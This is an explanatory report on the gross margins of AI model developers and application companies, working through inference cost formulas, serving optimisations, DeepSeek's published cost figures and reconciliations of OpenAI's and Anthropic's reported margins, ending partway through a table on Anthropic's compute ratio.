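# Gross margins of AI model developers and application companies, and how inference costs affect profitability

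## What gross margin measures and how money moves from customer to chip

Gross margin is the share of a company's revenue left after the direct costs of delivering its product. Investors use it to judge whether a business earns enough on its sales to cover its other expenses. For AI companies, the largest direct cost is usually computing. Model developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, train large AI models and sell access to them. Application companies sell products, such as the coding tool Cursor, that run on AI models, and they usually buy access to those models from a developer. A customer's payment for an AI product often passes through an application company, a model developer and a cloud provider, and some of it reaches a chipmaker. How much each company keeps depends on prices, computing costs and accounting choices, and no type of company is guaranteed a higher margin than the others.

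### Gross margin and operating margin

Revenue is what a company earns from its customers. BDC's *Gross profit margin*, a reference page from Canada's state-owned business development bank, defines it net of returns, allowances and discounts. Cost of revenue is the total of the direct costs. For a manufacturer these are mainly materials and factory labour; for an AI company they are mainly the computers that answer customers' requests, plus items such as customer support. Revenue minus cost of revenue is gross profit, and gross profit as a share of revenue is gross margin:

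gross margin = (revenue − cost of revenue) ÷ revenue × 100%

AccountingCoach's *Definition of Gross Profit* gives the example of a manufacturer with sales of $60,000 and direct costs of $39,000. Its gross profit is $21,000, and its gross margin is 35%. Some writers also use "gross margin" for the dollar amount, so readers may need to check which figure a writer means.

Operating margin subtracts more. It takes off operating expenses as well, chiefly research and development, sales and marketing, and administration:

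operating margin = (revenue − cost of revenue − operating expenses) ÷ revenue × 100%

Companies with similar gross margins can keep very different shares of their revenue as profit. NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips, reported revenue of $115.8 billion and a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, which is a gross profit of roughly $86.6 billion. Operating expenses were only $9.2 billion, leaving operating income of $77.5 billion and an operating margin of about 67%. The 69 listed business-software companies in *Is Your Margin My Opportunity in Software?* (2026) had a slightly higher gross margin, 76%, but their net income, the profit left after every expense including interest and tax, was close to zero because they had spent the difference on sales, marketing and product development.

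### Training, inference and tokens

A large AI model is a very large set of numbers, together with software that uses them to turn a request into a response. Training is the computation that sets those numbers. A developer has to train a model before selling it, and that training costs the same however many people use the model. Inference means running the trained model to answer requests, and its cost grows with use. Inference for paying customers goes into cost of revenue, so it reduces gross margin. Training does not, because developers generally record it under research and development.

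Models process text in tokens, which are pieces three or four characters long. Developers usually quote prices per million tokens, with one rate for input (the text a customer sends) and a higher rate for output (the text the model generates). For Anthropic's Opus models, the output rate is five times the input rate, according to PitchBook (2026). The hardware can process all the tokens in a prompt at once, but it has to generate the reply one token at a time and fetch the entire model from memory for each token.

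Other companies buy tokens through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to the developer's model and receive replies. At hypothetical prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, a request with 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens costs 1 cent for the input and 1.25 cents for the output, or 2.25 cents in all. An application company may make thousands of such requests a month for one customer.

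### Why ordinary software keeps 70–80% of revenue

Once a company has written an ordinary program, each new customer adds only small costs for storage, server time and perhaps support. SaaStr, a site for business-software founders and investors, says this is why such companies reach gross margins of 75–80%. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, puts the typical figure at 60–80% in one passage and 70–80% in another. Benchmarks from Aleph, which sells financial-planning software, show gross margins on software steady at 79–81% over four years, and 76–77% on total revenue. A range of 70–80% is therefore a reasonable yardstick, though plenty of sound companies fall below it.

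AI products have a different cost structure because every answer uses expensive processor time. Scale lowers the cost of each request because providers can group requests into batches, as PitchBook describes, so that one costly pass through the model's parameters serves many users at once. Even so, a request still costs far more than serving one more user of an ordinary program. Under a flat monthly subscription, a light user leaves most of the fee as gross profit, while a heavy user can cost more than the fee.

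Aleph's figures suggest how this may affect margins. Companies that charge purely by usage have a median gross margin of 62%, compared with 76–84% for those that sell various forms of subscription. Aleph attributes the lower margin to higher infrastructure and computing costs. The comparison is only suggestive because not all of these companies are AI companies.

Sources disagree about whether AI features have already lowered margins across the software industry. SaaStr describes companies that once had margins of 85% and now accept 60–70%. Aleph finds no material fall for the typical company. Both could be right if only a minority of software companies use AI heavily so far, but Aleph's four years of data are better evidence about the typical company than SaaStr's second-hand examples.

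### Following $100 down the chain

The figures in this example are invented. A customer pays an application company $100 for a month's use of an AI product. The application company pays a model developer $50 for model calls and spends $10 on hosting and support. That leaves it $40, a gross margin of 40%. The developer spends $20 of its $50 on compute to answer the calls. That leaves it $30, a gross margin of 60%.

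Now suppose the model takes more computing to run, so the same calls cost the developer $40. The application company's accounts do not change. The developer's gross profit falls to $10 and its margin to 20%, half the application company's.

| Company | Revenue | Direct costs | Gross profit | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application company | $100 | $60 | $40 | 40% |
| Model developer, compute costs $20 | $50 | $20 | $30 | 60% |
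| Model developer, compute costs $40 | $50 | $40 | $10 | 20% |

The two margins are equal when compute costs $30. When compute costs $20, the developer has the higher margin, but the application company makes more gross profit in dollars because it has twice the revenue. The price of the calls matters as much as their cost. If the developer charged $60 for the same calls, with compute still at $20 and other costs unchanged, its margin would rise to 67% and the application company's would fall to 30%.

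The developer's $20 goes to a cloud provider, a company such as Microsoft or Amazon that runs data centres and rents out computing capacity. Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* published figures from audited documents that the Financial Times independently verified. Of OpenAI's $7.5 billion cost of revenue in 2025, $6.047 billion, or about 81%, was a charge from Microsoft. OpenAI paid Microsoft a further $10.59 billion, recorded under research and development, which Zitron believes was most likely for training.

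Each company in the chain counts everything it receives as revenue. In the example, the application company, the developer and the cloud provider together report $170, although the customer spent only $100. Adding up AI companies' revenues therefore overstates what final customers pay.

The cloud provider pays for electricity, buildings and staff, but its biggest expense is equipment. Chips and other gear account for around 80% of a data centre's cost, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), an article on the prospectus Anthropic filed for its stock-market listing. A cloud provider normally buys this equipment in advance and spreads the cost in its accounts over the years it expects to use it, a practice called depreciation. The chipmaker has therefore usually been paid before the customer pays the $100, and part of the $20 goes towards recovering what the cloud provider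 spent on the equipment.

At its latest gross margin, NVIDIA keeps about $7.50 of every $10 in sales as gross profit. Its buyers are largely the companies in the middle of the chain. *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), secwatch.observer's summary of NVIDIA's regulatory filing, lists $60.1 billion of quarterly sales to "hyperscale" customers, which operate the largest data centres. NVIDIA was shipping its newest systems to Google Cloud, Microsoft's Azure, Oracle's cloud and the specialist providers CoreWeave and Nebius.

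Not every chain has all these links. OpenAI sells ChatGPT directly to the public, so it is both the developer and the application company, and no API payment is involved. Tully reports that Anthropic has begun in some cases to buy chips itself and put them in data centres that other companies operate, which means it takes on part of the cloud provider's usual spending. Payments can also run both ways. OpenAI has paid Microsoft about 20% of its revenue under a separate agreement, according to the estimate that Sevilla and colleagues use, while Microsoft paid OpenAI $303 million in 2025, according to Zitron.

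### The questions an analyst has to answer

The invented example is simple because it states every cost. For a real company, an analyst has to work through four questions in this order.

1. What does it cost to serve customers? The answer depends on how many tokens they use, which model and hardware handle the requests, and how much of the available capacity is doing useful work. In the example, a change in this one number reversed the ranking of the two companies.

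2. What does each company count as cost? Suppose the developer in the example spends a further $10 on compute for people who use a free version of its model. If it records the $10 as marketing, its gross margin stays at 60%. If it records the $10 as cost of revenue, the margin is 40%, with exactly the same cash spent. Published figures raise similar problems. Sevilla and colleagues leave OpenAI's revenue share with Microsoft out of their gross-margin estimate, although they acknowledge that standard US accounting would include it. Anthropic publishes a ratio of revenue to all its compute and infrastructure expense, which was 1.72 in the third quarter of 2026. It would be easy to turn that into a margin of 42%, but Sacra warns that the ratio includes spending beyond serving customers and does not establish a gross margin.

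3. Where are costs and prices heading? If the developer's compute bill falls from $20 to $10 and it still charges $50, its margin rises from 60% to 80%. If it cuts its price by the same $10, its gross profit stays at $30 and the application company gains the $10, unless that company's own customers then obtain a lower price too. A forecast of cheaper computing is therefore not yet a forecast of higher margins for any particular company.

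4. What must gross profit still pay for? An application company has to cover its sales staff and its engineers. A developer has to cover those and the training of its next model as well. OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, by Zitron's figures, against revenue of $13.07 billion. Even a gross margin of 100% would have left it with an operating loss that year.

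## Working out what it costs to serve a model

A developer pays for computers by the hour and sells tokens. To find the cost of serving a model, an analyst divides the hourly bill by the tokens the hardware actually produces in that hour:

cost per million tokens = hourly hardware cost ÷ (tokens per hour at full load × utilisation) × 1,000,000

Utilisation here means actual output as a share of what the hardware could produce at full load. Suppose a server costs $16 an hour and can produce 20,000 tokens a second. That is 72 million tokens an hour, so at full load a million tokens cost about $0.22. If customer requests use only 40% of that capacity, the server still costs $16 an hour but produces only 28.8 million tokens, so a million tokens cost about $0.56.

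### Filling in the formula

The hourly cost depends on whether a company owns its hardware or rents it. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) put the cost of a server with eight of NVIDIA's B300 chips at $1.013 million over five years, including power, cooling and maintenance. That comes to $0.38 a minute for the server, or about $2.85 an hour for each chip. Renting on demand costs more. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (Patil, 2026) used a list price of $6.98 an hour for an H100, an older NVIDIA chip, and put reserved or interruptible capacity at 30–70% of the on-demand price.

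A server's output at full load depends on the model, the chip, the software and how fast each user's reply has to arrive. The measured output also depends on which tokens the analyst counts. Some published costs are per output token, while others are per token of input and output combined, which gives a much lower figure for the same server.

Utilisation is the easiest term to get wrong, because many cost calculators assume it. Patil measured it by running three open models on H100s at seven rates of incoming requests. Mixtral 8x7B cost $15.25 per million output tokens at one request a second and $0.87 at 25 requests a second. It ran on a pair of chips that cost $13.96 an hour. Each request produced 256 output tokens, so the pair generated only about 256 tokens a second at the lower rate, compared with roughly 4,500 at the higher one. Patil also found that monitoring software can show a chip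 as busy when it is serving a single user, so its reading can't replace a token count.

These were small models on one or two chips. A large developer pools requests from many customers, so it should rarely be near the idle end of Patil's range, but its demand still rises and falls over the day.

### Why reading a prompt costs less than writing an answer

Two properties of a chip set its output: how fast it does arithmetic and how fast it fetches data from memory, known as memory bandwidth. To generate a token, the chip has to fetch the model's parameters and perform about two operations with each of them. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, expresses this for a model on a single chip:

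time per step = the larger of (p × N ÷ B) and (2 × N × b ÷ C)

N is the number of parameters, p the bytes per parameter, B the memory bandwidth, b the number of requests in the batch, and C the chip's operations per second. Each step produces one token for every request in the batch.

An H100 can fetch 3.3 trillion bytes and perform 1,000 trillion operations a second. For a model with 8 billion parameters of two bytes each, fetching the parameters takes about 4.8 milliseconds, and the arithmetic for one request takes 0.016 milliseconds. With a single user, the arithmetic circuits are idle nearly all the time. With 300 requests in the batch, the chip still fetches the parameters only once, the arithmetic also takes 4.8 milliseconds, and the cost per token is 300 times lower. Adding more requests slows down every user without lowering the cost per token further.

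A chip can process all of a prompt's tokens at once, like a ready-made batch. Erdil estimates that hardware uses at least 50% of its arithmetic capacity when it reads prompts, compared with about 17% when it generates text with a 70-billion-parameter model. On those figures, an input token should cost about a third as much as an output token.

The chip also has to fetch the KV cache, which holds the model's intermediate results for everything earlier in the conversation. Batching does not help much, because each user has a different conversation. Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters, stores about 360 kilobytes per token of context. At a context of 100,000 tokens, the hardware has to fetch 36 gigabytes for every new token. Erdil calculates that fetching this data alone costs $6.06 per million output tokens at $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek-V3 stores only about 60 kilobytes per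 token, so fetching the same length of context costs about a sixth as much.

Response speed is the other limit, since large batches make each user wait longer for each token. A quoted cost per token therefore means little without the response speed. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026), a set of hardware tests by the research firm SemiAnalysis, found that running DeepSeek's R1 model on NVIDIA's B200 chips cost about $0.56 per million output tokens when each user received 50 tokens a second, and about $4 at 125 tokens a second, or seven times the cost for 2.5 times the speed. Anthropic's "fast mode" for Opus 4.6 offered a similar trade-off, with about 2.5 times the speed for 6–12 times the price. The trade-off gets steeper at higher speeds. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* (2026) describes a test with a different model in which raising the speed from 25 to 260 tokens a second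 per user cut each chip's total output from about 5,900 tokens a second to 200.

### What engineers can change

Most of the engineering work on serving costs aims to get more tokens per hour out of the same hardware.

| Lever | Term it changes | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Larger batches | Tokens per hour | One fetch of the parameters serves more requests |
| Caching | Tokens per hour | The hardware skips text it has already processed |
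| Lower numerical precision | Tokens per hour | Each parameter takes up fewer bytes |
| Sparse models | Tokens per hour | Each token needs less arithmetic |
| Speculative decoding | Tokens per hour | One fetch of the parameters can yield several tokens |
| Separate machines for reading and writing | Tokens per hour and utilisation | Each group of machines does the work that suits it |
| Newer or custom chips | Hourly cost and tokens per hour | Faster hardware, usually at a higher hourly cost |

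**Larger batches** account for most of Patil's results, because more requests per second meant fuller batches. Memory limits batch size, since it has to hold the model and the stored context of every request in the batch, and long conversations fill it quickly.

**Caching.** A provider that stores the context of a conversation does not have to process the same text again at the next turn. How much it can store depends on memory. In *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) replayed real coding sessions on two NVIDIA chips. The B300, which has 50% more memory than the B200, served 384 sessions at once with 91% of the input already in its own fast memory. The B200 served 196 with 73% in fast memory, and had to draw nearly 20% from slower server memory. Software also affects how much of the cache gets used. In one set-up with another model, each group of chips kept its own part of the cache,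 and a session that landed on the wrong group had to start again. The cache hit rate was 28.8% when 96% was possible.

**Lower numerical precision.** Storing each parameter in fewer bits reduces the data the chip has to fetch. In Erdil's model, serving Meta's Llama 3 70B costs $0.70 per million tokens with 16-bit parameters, $0.37 with 8-bit and $0.23 with 4-bit. Patil measured smaller gains from moving to 8 bits. Peak output rose by 31% for a conventional model and by 69–74% for two sparse ones, equivalent to cost reductions of about 24% and 41–43%. On the older A100, which has no circuits for this 8-bit format, the conventional model produced less at 8 bits than at 16. Lower precision can also make answers worse. Patel and colleagues found that R1 scored very slightly lower at 4 bits than at 8, but their mathematics test was easy and may not reveal larger losses on harder tasks.

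**Sparse models** use only some of their parameters for each token. R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion at a time, because it sends each token to 8 of 256 blocks called experts. This cuts arithmetic sharply but memory traffic much less, because different requests in a batch need different experts. If routing were random, the share of experts in use for a batch of b requests would be 1 − (1 − 8/256)^b, by Erdil's formula, or 64% for a batch of 32 and 98% for a batch of 128. Patel and colleagues measured 50–60% at 32. A sparse model therefore needs very large batches to reach its lowest cost, and large providers spread its experts over many chips to get them. When 32 chips share one copy of R1, they fetch about 670 billion parameters per step in total, whereas five separate copies would fetch 3.35 trillion.

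In **speculative decoding**, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in a single pass. If the large model has an 80% chance of accepting each drafted token, a draft of four yields about three tokens per pass. Patel and colleagues tested a variant in which extra parts of the large model do the drafting. On NVIDIA's GB300, at 150 tokens a second per user, it cut the cost per million tokens from about $2.35 to $0.11. This 21-fold saving was so large because ordinary generation has to use small batches at that speed. In another comparison, the cost fell from $0.251 to $0.057. Gains shrink as batches grow because a full batch leaves less spare computing capacity for checking drafts.

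**Separate machines can read prompts and write replies.** When the same chips do both jobs, each new prompt interrupts the replies in progress. Patel and colleagues found that splitting the work raised output per chip at almost all response speeds. The best ratio ranged from up to four reading units per writing unit, for long prompts with slow replies, to three or four writing units per reading unit, for fast replies. However, splitting the work requires sending the stored context across the network, about 500 megabytes for an 8,192-token prompt to R1. On AMD's MI355X chips, the split helped only with large batches and slow replies, and it performed poorly when combined with 4-bit precision and widely spread experts, so multiplying the gains from separate techniques could overstate the total.

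**Newer or custom chips.** Patel and colleagues got 9.7 to 65 times as many tokens per dollar from NVIDIA's Blackwell generation as from the older Hopper generation. The 65-fold gain applies at 116 tokens a second per user, a speed at which Hopper performs poorly. Quilici and colleagues measured 12 times the performance per dollar on the B300 as on the H100 in coding sessions with the model Qwen3.5.

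Upgrading to a newer chip within a generation does not always lower the cost per token. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar* puts the hourly cost to a large cloud company at $1.86 for a GB200 chip and $2.31 for the newer GB300. At 141 tokens a second per user, a million tokens cost $0.70 on the GB200 and $0.83 on the GB300. These figures imply that the GB300 cost 24% more per hour but produced only about 5% more tokens. The choice of chip can greatly affect costs at high speeds. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* lists costs from $1.41 to $5.92 for serving DeepSeek V4 Pro at 200 tokens a second per user, all on Blackwell hardware.

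Custom chips, such as those from Cerebras and Groq, put large amounts of fast memory on the processor so that individual users get replies very quickly. The financial risk is that these chips sit idle if too few customers pay for speed, whereas an owner of ordinary chips can switch them between processing prompts, generating replies at normal speed and generating fast replies as demand changes.

Better software can also lower costs on hardware a company already owns. According to SemiAnalysis, AMD's engineers raised performance on DeepSeek V4 more than 100-fold within 26 days of its release, although the initial software barely worked.

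### DeepSeek's account of its own costs

Developers rarely publish the numbers that go into the formula. DeepSeek did in March 2025, in a post covering 24 hours of serving its V3 and R1 models. The figures are old by industry standards but complete enough to check.

DeepSeek's *Day 6* reports an average of 226.75 servers in use, each with eight NVIDIA H800 chips, and assumes a rental price of $2 per chip-hour:

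226.75 × 8 × 24 × $2 = $87,072

The models processed 608 billion input tokens that day, 342 billion of them from cache, and produced 168 billion output tokens. DeepSeek worked out what it would have earned if it had charged R1's prices for every token.

| Tokens | Quantity | Price per million | Theoretical revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input from cache | 342 billion | $0.14 | $47,880 |
| Other input | 266 billion | $0.55 | $146,300 |
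| Output | 168 billion | $2.19 | $367,920 |
| Total | 776 billion | | $562,100 |

DeepSeek's own total is $562,027, and the small difference comes from rounding in the token counts. Subtracting the cost leaves a theoretical profit of $474,955. DeepSeek divided this by cost:

$474,955 ÷ $87,072 = 545%

Gross margin divides the same profit by revenue:

$474,955 ÷ $562,027 = 84.5%

The Decoder, a technology news site, reported the 545% as a "theoretical profit margin", which could be confusing because a gross margin can't exceed 100%. The 545% is the ratio of profit to cost. Dividing that ratio by one plus itself gives the gross margin, which is 5.45 ÷ 6.45 = 84.5%.

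The post's figures can also be used to estimate the costs of reading and writing separately. A server handled about 73,700 input tokens a second when reading, including cached ones, or produced about 14,800 output tokens a second when writing. At $16 an hour per server, reading cost about $0.06 per million input tokens and writing about $0.30 per million output tokens. At those speeds, the day's traffic needed about 95 servers for reading and 131 for writing, which together match the reported average of nearly 227.

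DeepSeek kept its costs down partly by moving servers to research and training at night. If it had used its peak of 278 servers to serve customers for the full 24 hours, the cost would have been about $106,750 and its theoretical margin would have fallen to 81%.

Actual revenue was much lower than $562,027 because, according to DeepSeek, V3 was cheaper than R1, the website and app were free to use, and developers got discounts at night. The post does not give the actual figure. If DeepSeek collected half the theoretical amount, its margin on these costs would have been 69%. If it collected a quarter, the margin would have been 38%, and if it collected less than about 15.5%, it would have lost money on serving. The cost is also uncertain because the rent of $2 per chip-hour is an assumption. At $3, the theoretical margin would be about 77%. The post does show that, at the $2 rent, DeepSeek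 could serve its models for far less than R1's list price.

Patel and colleagues made a similar estimate from the outside for Crusoe, a cloud company that sold access to R1 at $1.35 per million input tokens and $5.40 per million output tokens. They put its costs at no more than $0.226 for input and $2.955 for output, which implies gross margins of up to 83% and 45%. Those costs assume full load. At 55% utilisation, the output cost would rise to about $5.37, leaving almost no margin on output.

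### From cost per token to cost per task

Customers want a finished piece of work, and two models with the same cost per token can use very different numbers of tokens to finish it. For one task:

cost per task = the sum, over all model calls, of (new input tokens × their cost) + (cached input tokens × their cost) + (output tokens × their cost)

A developer can enter its own serving costs, and an application company can enter the prices it pays.

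Many models work through a problem in reasoning tokens before they answer. These tokens count as output even when the user never sees them. If a model needs 4,500 reasoning tokens to write a 500-token answer, the output costs ten times as much as the answer alone would. Zhu, Jacob and colleagues collected coding sessions for *TraceLab* and found that reasoning made up about 41% of the output from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex.

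An agent is a model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a file editor. Each task also takes many calls to the model, and each call has to include what happened before, so the context grows as the agent works. A hypothetical agent starts with 10,000 tokens of context, adds 2,000 at each further step and writes 500 tokens per step. New input costs $5 per million tokens, cached input $0.50 and output $25.

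| | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Total input tokens | 190,000 | 580,000 |
| Of which new | 28,000 | 48,000 |
| Output tokens | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Cost without caching | $1.08 | $3.15 |
| Cost with caching | $0.35 | $0.76 |

Doubling the number of steps triples the input. Caching lowers the bill for both tasks by more than two-thirds, but the longer task still costs more than twice as much as the shorter one.

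Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern in about 4,300 real sessions in which 43 developers used OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. On average, a developer's request led to 8.8 model calls and cost $1.01 at the companies' API list prices. The median cost was $0.33, and the most expensive 1% of requests cost more than $9.33 each. Re-reading cached context accounted for 59.5% of the cost, new input for 29.2% and output for 11.2%. The median call read about 119,000 tokens from cache and produced 214. The dollar figures are based on list prices, so they show what an application company might pay, not what OpenAI or Anthropic spends on serving.

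Providers store cached context only for a limited time. Zhu and colleagues found an overall hit rate of 95.7%, but most of the misses occurred because the provider had discarded the stored context while a person was reading or typing. The hardware then had to process the whole history again. Those misses made it process 3.8 times as many tokens as new text did.

Costs measured on short, single exchanges may therefore be a poor guide to the cost of serving agents. The median request in SemiAnalysis' *AgentX v1.0 methodology* has 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens, whereas requests in the firm's older standard test have about 8,000 and 1,000. Several chips could serve DeepSeek V4 Pro at 200 tokens a second per user in the older test, but none of those with results for the agent workload reached that speed on it.

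Failed attempts add to the cost as well. If each attempt is equally likely to succeed and the agent simply tries again after a failure:

cost per completed task = cost per attempt ÷ success rate

The ten-step task costs $0.35 per attempt with caching. At a success rate of 70%, each completed task costs about $0.50. With a model that is half the price per token but succeeds only 30% of the time, each completed task costs about $0.58, excluding the cost of the time spent finding failures.

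## Working out a model developer's gross margin

Analysts can calculate several gross margins for the same model developer, even if they know exactly what each request costs to serve. The margin depends on whether they count the cost of serving free users, where the company records payments to cloud partners, how it divides computing costs between serving customers and research, and whether it records partner sales in full or only the share it keeps. News reports often give a margin for OpenAI or Anthropic without listing the costs it includes, so much of the work is finding out what each figure covers.

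### How accounting choices change the margin

Many businesses buy access to models through a cloud platform, such as Amazon's Bedrock, instead of directly from the developer. Suppose a customer pays $100 this way. The platform keeps a $20 fee, and the developer spends $40 on compute. That leaves the developer with $40, but its gross margin can be 40%, 50% or 60%, depending on how it accounts for the fee.

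| Treatment of the $20 fee | Revenue | Cost of revenue | Gross profit | Gross margin | Margin with free users' compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sale as revenue, fee in cost of revenue | $100 | $60 | $40 | 40% | 30% |
| Full sale as revenue, fee in sales and marketing | $100 | $40 | $60 | 60% | 50% |
| Only the developer's share as revenue | $80 | $40 | $40 | 50% | 37.5% |

The last column assumes the developer also spends $10 on compute for users of a free version and counts this as a direct cost.

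Accounting rules limit the choice between reporting full and net revenue. A company that controls a service until the customer receives it is the "principal" and records the full price. If the cloud platform is the principal, the developer records only what the platform pays it. Before Anthropic published its accounts, Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* named this classification as a likely focus for regulators and investors.

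The two largest developers record at least some partner sales differently. According to Sacra's *OpenAI*, Anthropic counts the full amount that customers pay through Amazon's and Google's clouds as revenue and the partners' share as an expense. OpenAI counts only its own share of certain sales through partners such as Microsoft. Anthropic therefore records more revenue than it would under OpenAI's method, but keeps the same amount of money.

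Sevilla and colleagues use a 20% rate for OpenAI's revenue share with Microsoft, so counting the share as cost of revenue lowers OpenAI's gross margin by 20 percentage points. According to Sacra, terms agreed in May 2026 cap these payments at a total of $38 billion through 2030, down from an earlier projection of about $135 billion. OpenAI's gross margin could therefore rise over the next few years even if the cost of serving a request stays the same.

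The argument for recording free users' compute as marketing is that some of them later subscribe. That argument weakens once free users see advertisements, because serving them then produces revenue directly. Sacra estimates OpenAI's advertising revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion in August 2026.

Developers also use the same chips for customers and for research, as DeepSeek did when it moved servers to research at night. Suppose a developer rents servers for $100 million and earns $150 million from customers. Customers' requests take up 60% of the server hours, research takes up 30%, and the other 10% are idle. The gross margin is 60% if the developer counts the idle hours as a research cost and 53% if it counts them as a cost of serving customers. Splitting them in proportion to use gives 56%. Counting them as a cost of serving customers is reasonable if the company keeps the spare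 capacity for peaks in demand, but an outsider usually can't tell why a server was idle.

A company may also pay different prices for similar computing capacity. If it assigns its cheapest contracts to serving customers and its most expensive ones to research, its gross margin rises even though its total spending has not changed.

### Reconciling OpenAI's 33% and 70%

OpenAI's gross margin fell from 40% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, according to The Information, a technology news site. OpenAI had forecast 46%, but its cloud server costs grew faster than its revenue.

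OpenAI's internal compute margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of running models for paying users. *OpenAI sees better margins on business sales, report says* (Bergen, 2025) gives this margin as about 35% in January 2024, 52% at the end of 2024 and 70% in October 2025. The figures come from a report by The Information, which relied on one person familiar with them. OpenAI declined to comment.

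The 33% and the 70% are compatible because they cover different costs and different periods. A rough reconstruction, using OpenAI's 2025 revenue of $13.07 billion, looks like this:

| Step | Change in points | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Compute margin in October 2025 | | 70% |
| Replace October with an average for the year | −9 | 61% |
| Subtract free users' inference, about $2.9 billion | −22 | 39% |
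| Subtract other direct costs, about $0.8 billion | −6 | 33% |

The average for the year is the midpoint between 52% and 70%. The cost of free users comes from PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026), which estimates that OpenAI served 910 million non-paying users at about $3.20 each, and includes this cost in calculating the 33% margin. The last $0.8 billion is the remainder, which could include customer support and payment processing.

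The reconstruction implies that OpenAI spent $5.1 billion on inference for paying users and $8.0 billion on all inference. Sacra puts the total at $8.4 billion, which is close enough to suggest that free users account for most of the gap between the two margins.

According to the same report, which Bergen cites, OpenAI had a better compute margin on paid accounts than Anthropic, but Anthropic used its overall server spending more efficiently. Free use may also explain this difference, since a company with hundreds of millions of free users can have a high margin on paid accounts and still use its total server spending inefficiently.

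### What OpenAI's audited accounts add

The audited figures that Zitron published do not match the reported gross margins.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.70 billion | $13.07 billion |
| Cost of revenue | $2.65 billion | $7.50 billion |
| Gross margin from the accounts | 28% | 43% |
| Gross margin reported by The Information | 40% | 33% |

The margin rose by 15 points in the accounts but fell by seven in The Information's report. A single cost included in only one version can't explain this, because an analyst would have to remove about $0.4 billion of costs from the accounts for 2024 but add about $1.3 billion for 2025 to get the reported margins.

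The accounts could fit two treatments of Microsoft's revenue share and the cost of inference for free users. In the first, cost of revenue consists mainly of inference for paying users and the payments to Microsoft. Assuming the midpoint of the compute margin and a 20% revenue share, those two items come to $7.7 billion for 2025, compared with $7.5 billion in the accounts, and $2.8 billion for 2024, compared with $2.65 billion. Inference for free users would then have to be in another line, most likely sales and marketing.

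The difficulty with this explanation is that Microsoft received only 9% of OpenAI's sales and marketing spending, or $527 million, compared with 55% of its research spending, as Cape Fear Advisors calculated in *OpenAI, adding it up*. If sales and marketing included $2.9 billion of inference for free users, companies other than Microsoft must have supplied most of that inference.

In the second treatment, cost of revenue includes most of the inference for free users, and OpenAI deducts Microsoft's share before it reports revenue. Inference for paying users would account for $5.1 billion of the $7.5 billion in 2025. The remaining $2.4 billion is not far from PitchBook's estimate for free users. This also explains why Microsoft's charge for sales and marketing was so small.

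The totals fit reasonably well whether or not OpenAI included the cost of serving free users in its cost of revenue, so they can't show on their own which it did. If OpenAI left that cost out, adding the $2.9 billion would lower its 2025 gross margin from 43% to about 20%.

The reported 40% for 2024 fits neither version well. It implies direct costs of $2.2 billion, and inference for paying users alone would have cost about $2.1 billion, which leaves almost nothing for free users or for Microsoft. The reported fall from 40% to 33% may therefore come partly from a change in what the figure covers. It is weak evidence that OpenAI's business with paying customers became less profitable, and the compute margin and the accounts both suggest that it became more profitable.

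The split between serving and research costs affects gross margin as much as free users do. If a tenth of the $10.59 billion that Microsoft charged OpenAI for research and development in 2025 was for serving customers, OpenAI's reported gross margin for the year would fall from 43% to about 35%. Each $1 billion reclassified between the two categories changes the margin by nearly eight percentage points.

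The available figures for 2026 cover revenue and operating losses but not gross margin. Sacra puts OpenAI's revenue at $5.7 billion in the first quarter and $6.7 billion in the second. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) puts it at $10 billion in the third. If fourth-quarter revenue only matches the third, the year's total will be $32.4 billion. Sacra also cites a projection of $14.1 billion in inference costs for 2026. Subtracting those costs would leave a margin of 56% before any other direct costs.

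That is probably too high. Revenue rose by nearly 50% in a single quarter, and OpenAI likely had to spend more on inference than it had projected in order to serve the extra demand. If inference costs $20 billion instead, the margin before other direct costs would be 38%.

### Anthropic's path from −94% to its prospectus

Anthropic's gross margin was −94% in 2024, according to The Information, meaning the company spent $1.94 on direct costs for every dollar of revenue. In December 2025 it expected a margin of 40% for that year, 10 points below its earlier goal. At that margin, direct costs are 60 cents per dollar of revenue. Tunguz's *Revenue per megawatt* gives a range of 40–50% for 2025.

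The prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026, and updated in November with third-quarter results, gives much more detail about costs, but gross margin is still not easy to calculate from it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported revenue of $17 billion, total operating expenses of $17.5 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. The operating expenses account for the whole difference between revenue and the loss, so they must include the cost of serving customers, which an analyst has to separate out to calculate a gross margin.

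The nearest item is compute and infrastructure expense, which also covers research. Anthropic's ratio of revenue to this expense, the compute efficiency ratio, gives the margin that would remain if customers had to pay for all the compute:

margin after all compute = 1 − (1 ÷ compute efficiency ratio)

The entries below show the ratio over nearly two years, using figures from Sacra's *Anthropic*, Tully and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Some come from subtracting one reported period's figures from another's.

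| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Ratio | Margin after all compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First nine months of 2025 | $2.5 billion | $4.4 billion | 0.58 | −72% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | $2.0 billion | About $3.0 billion | 0.67–0.69 | −49% to −45% |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | 1.40 | 28% |
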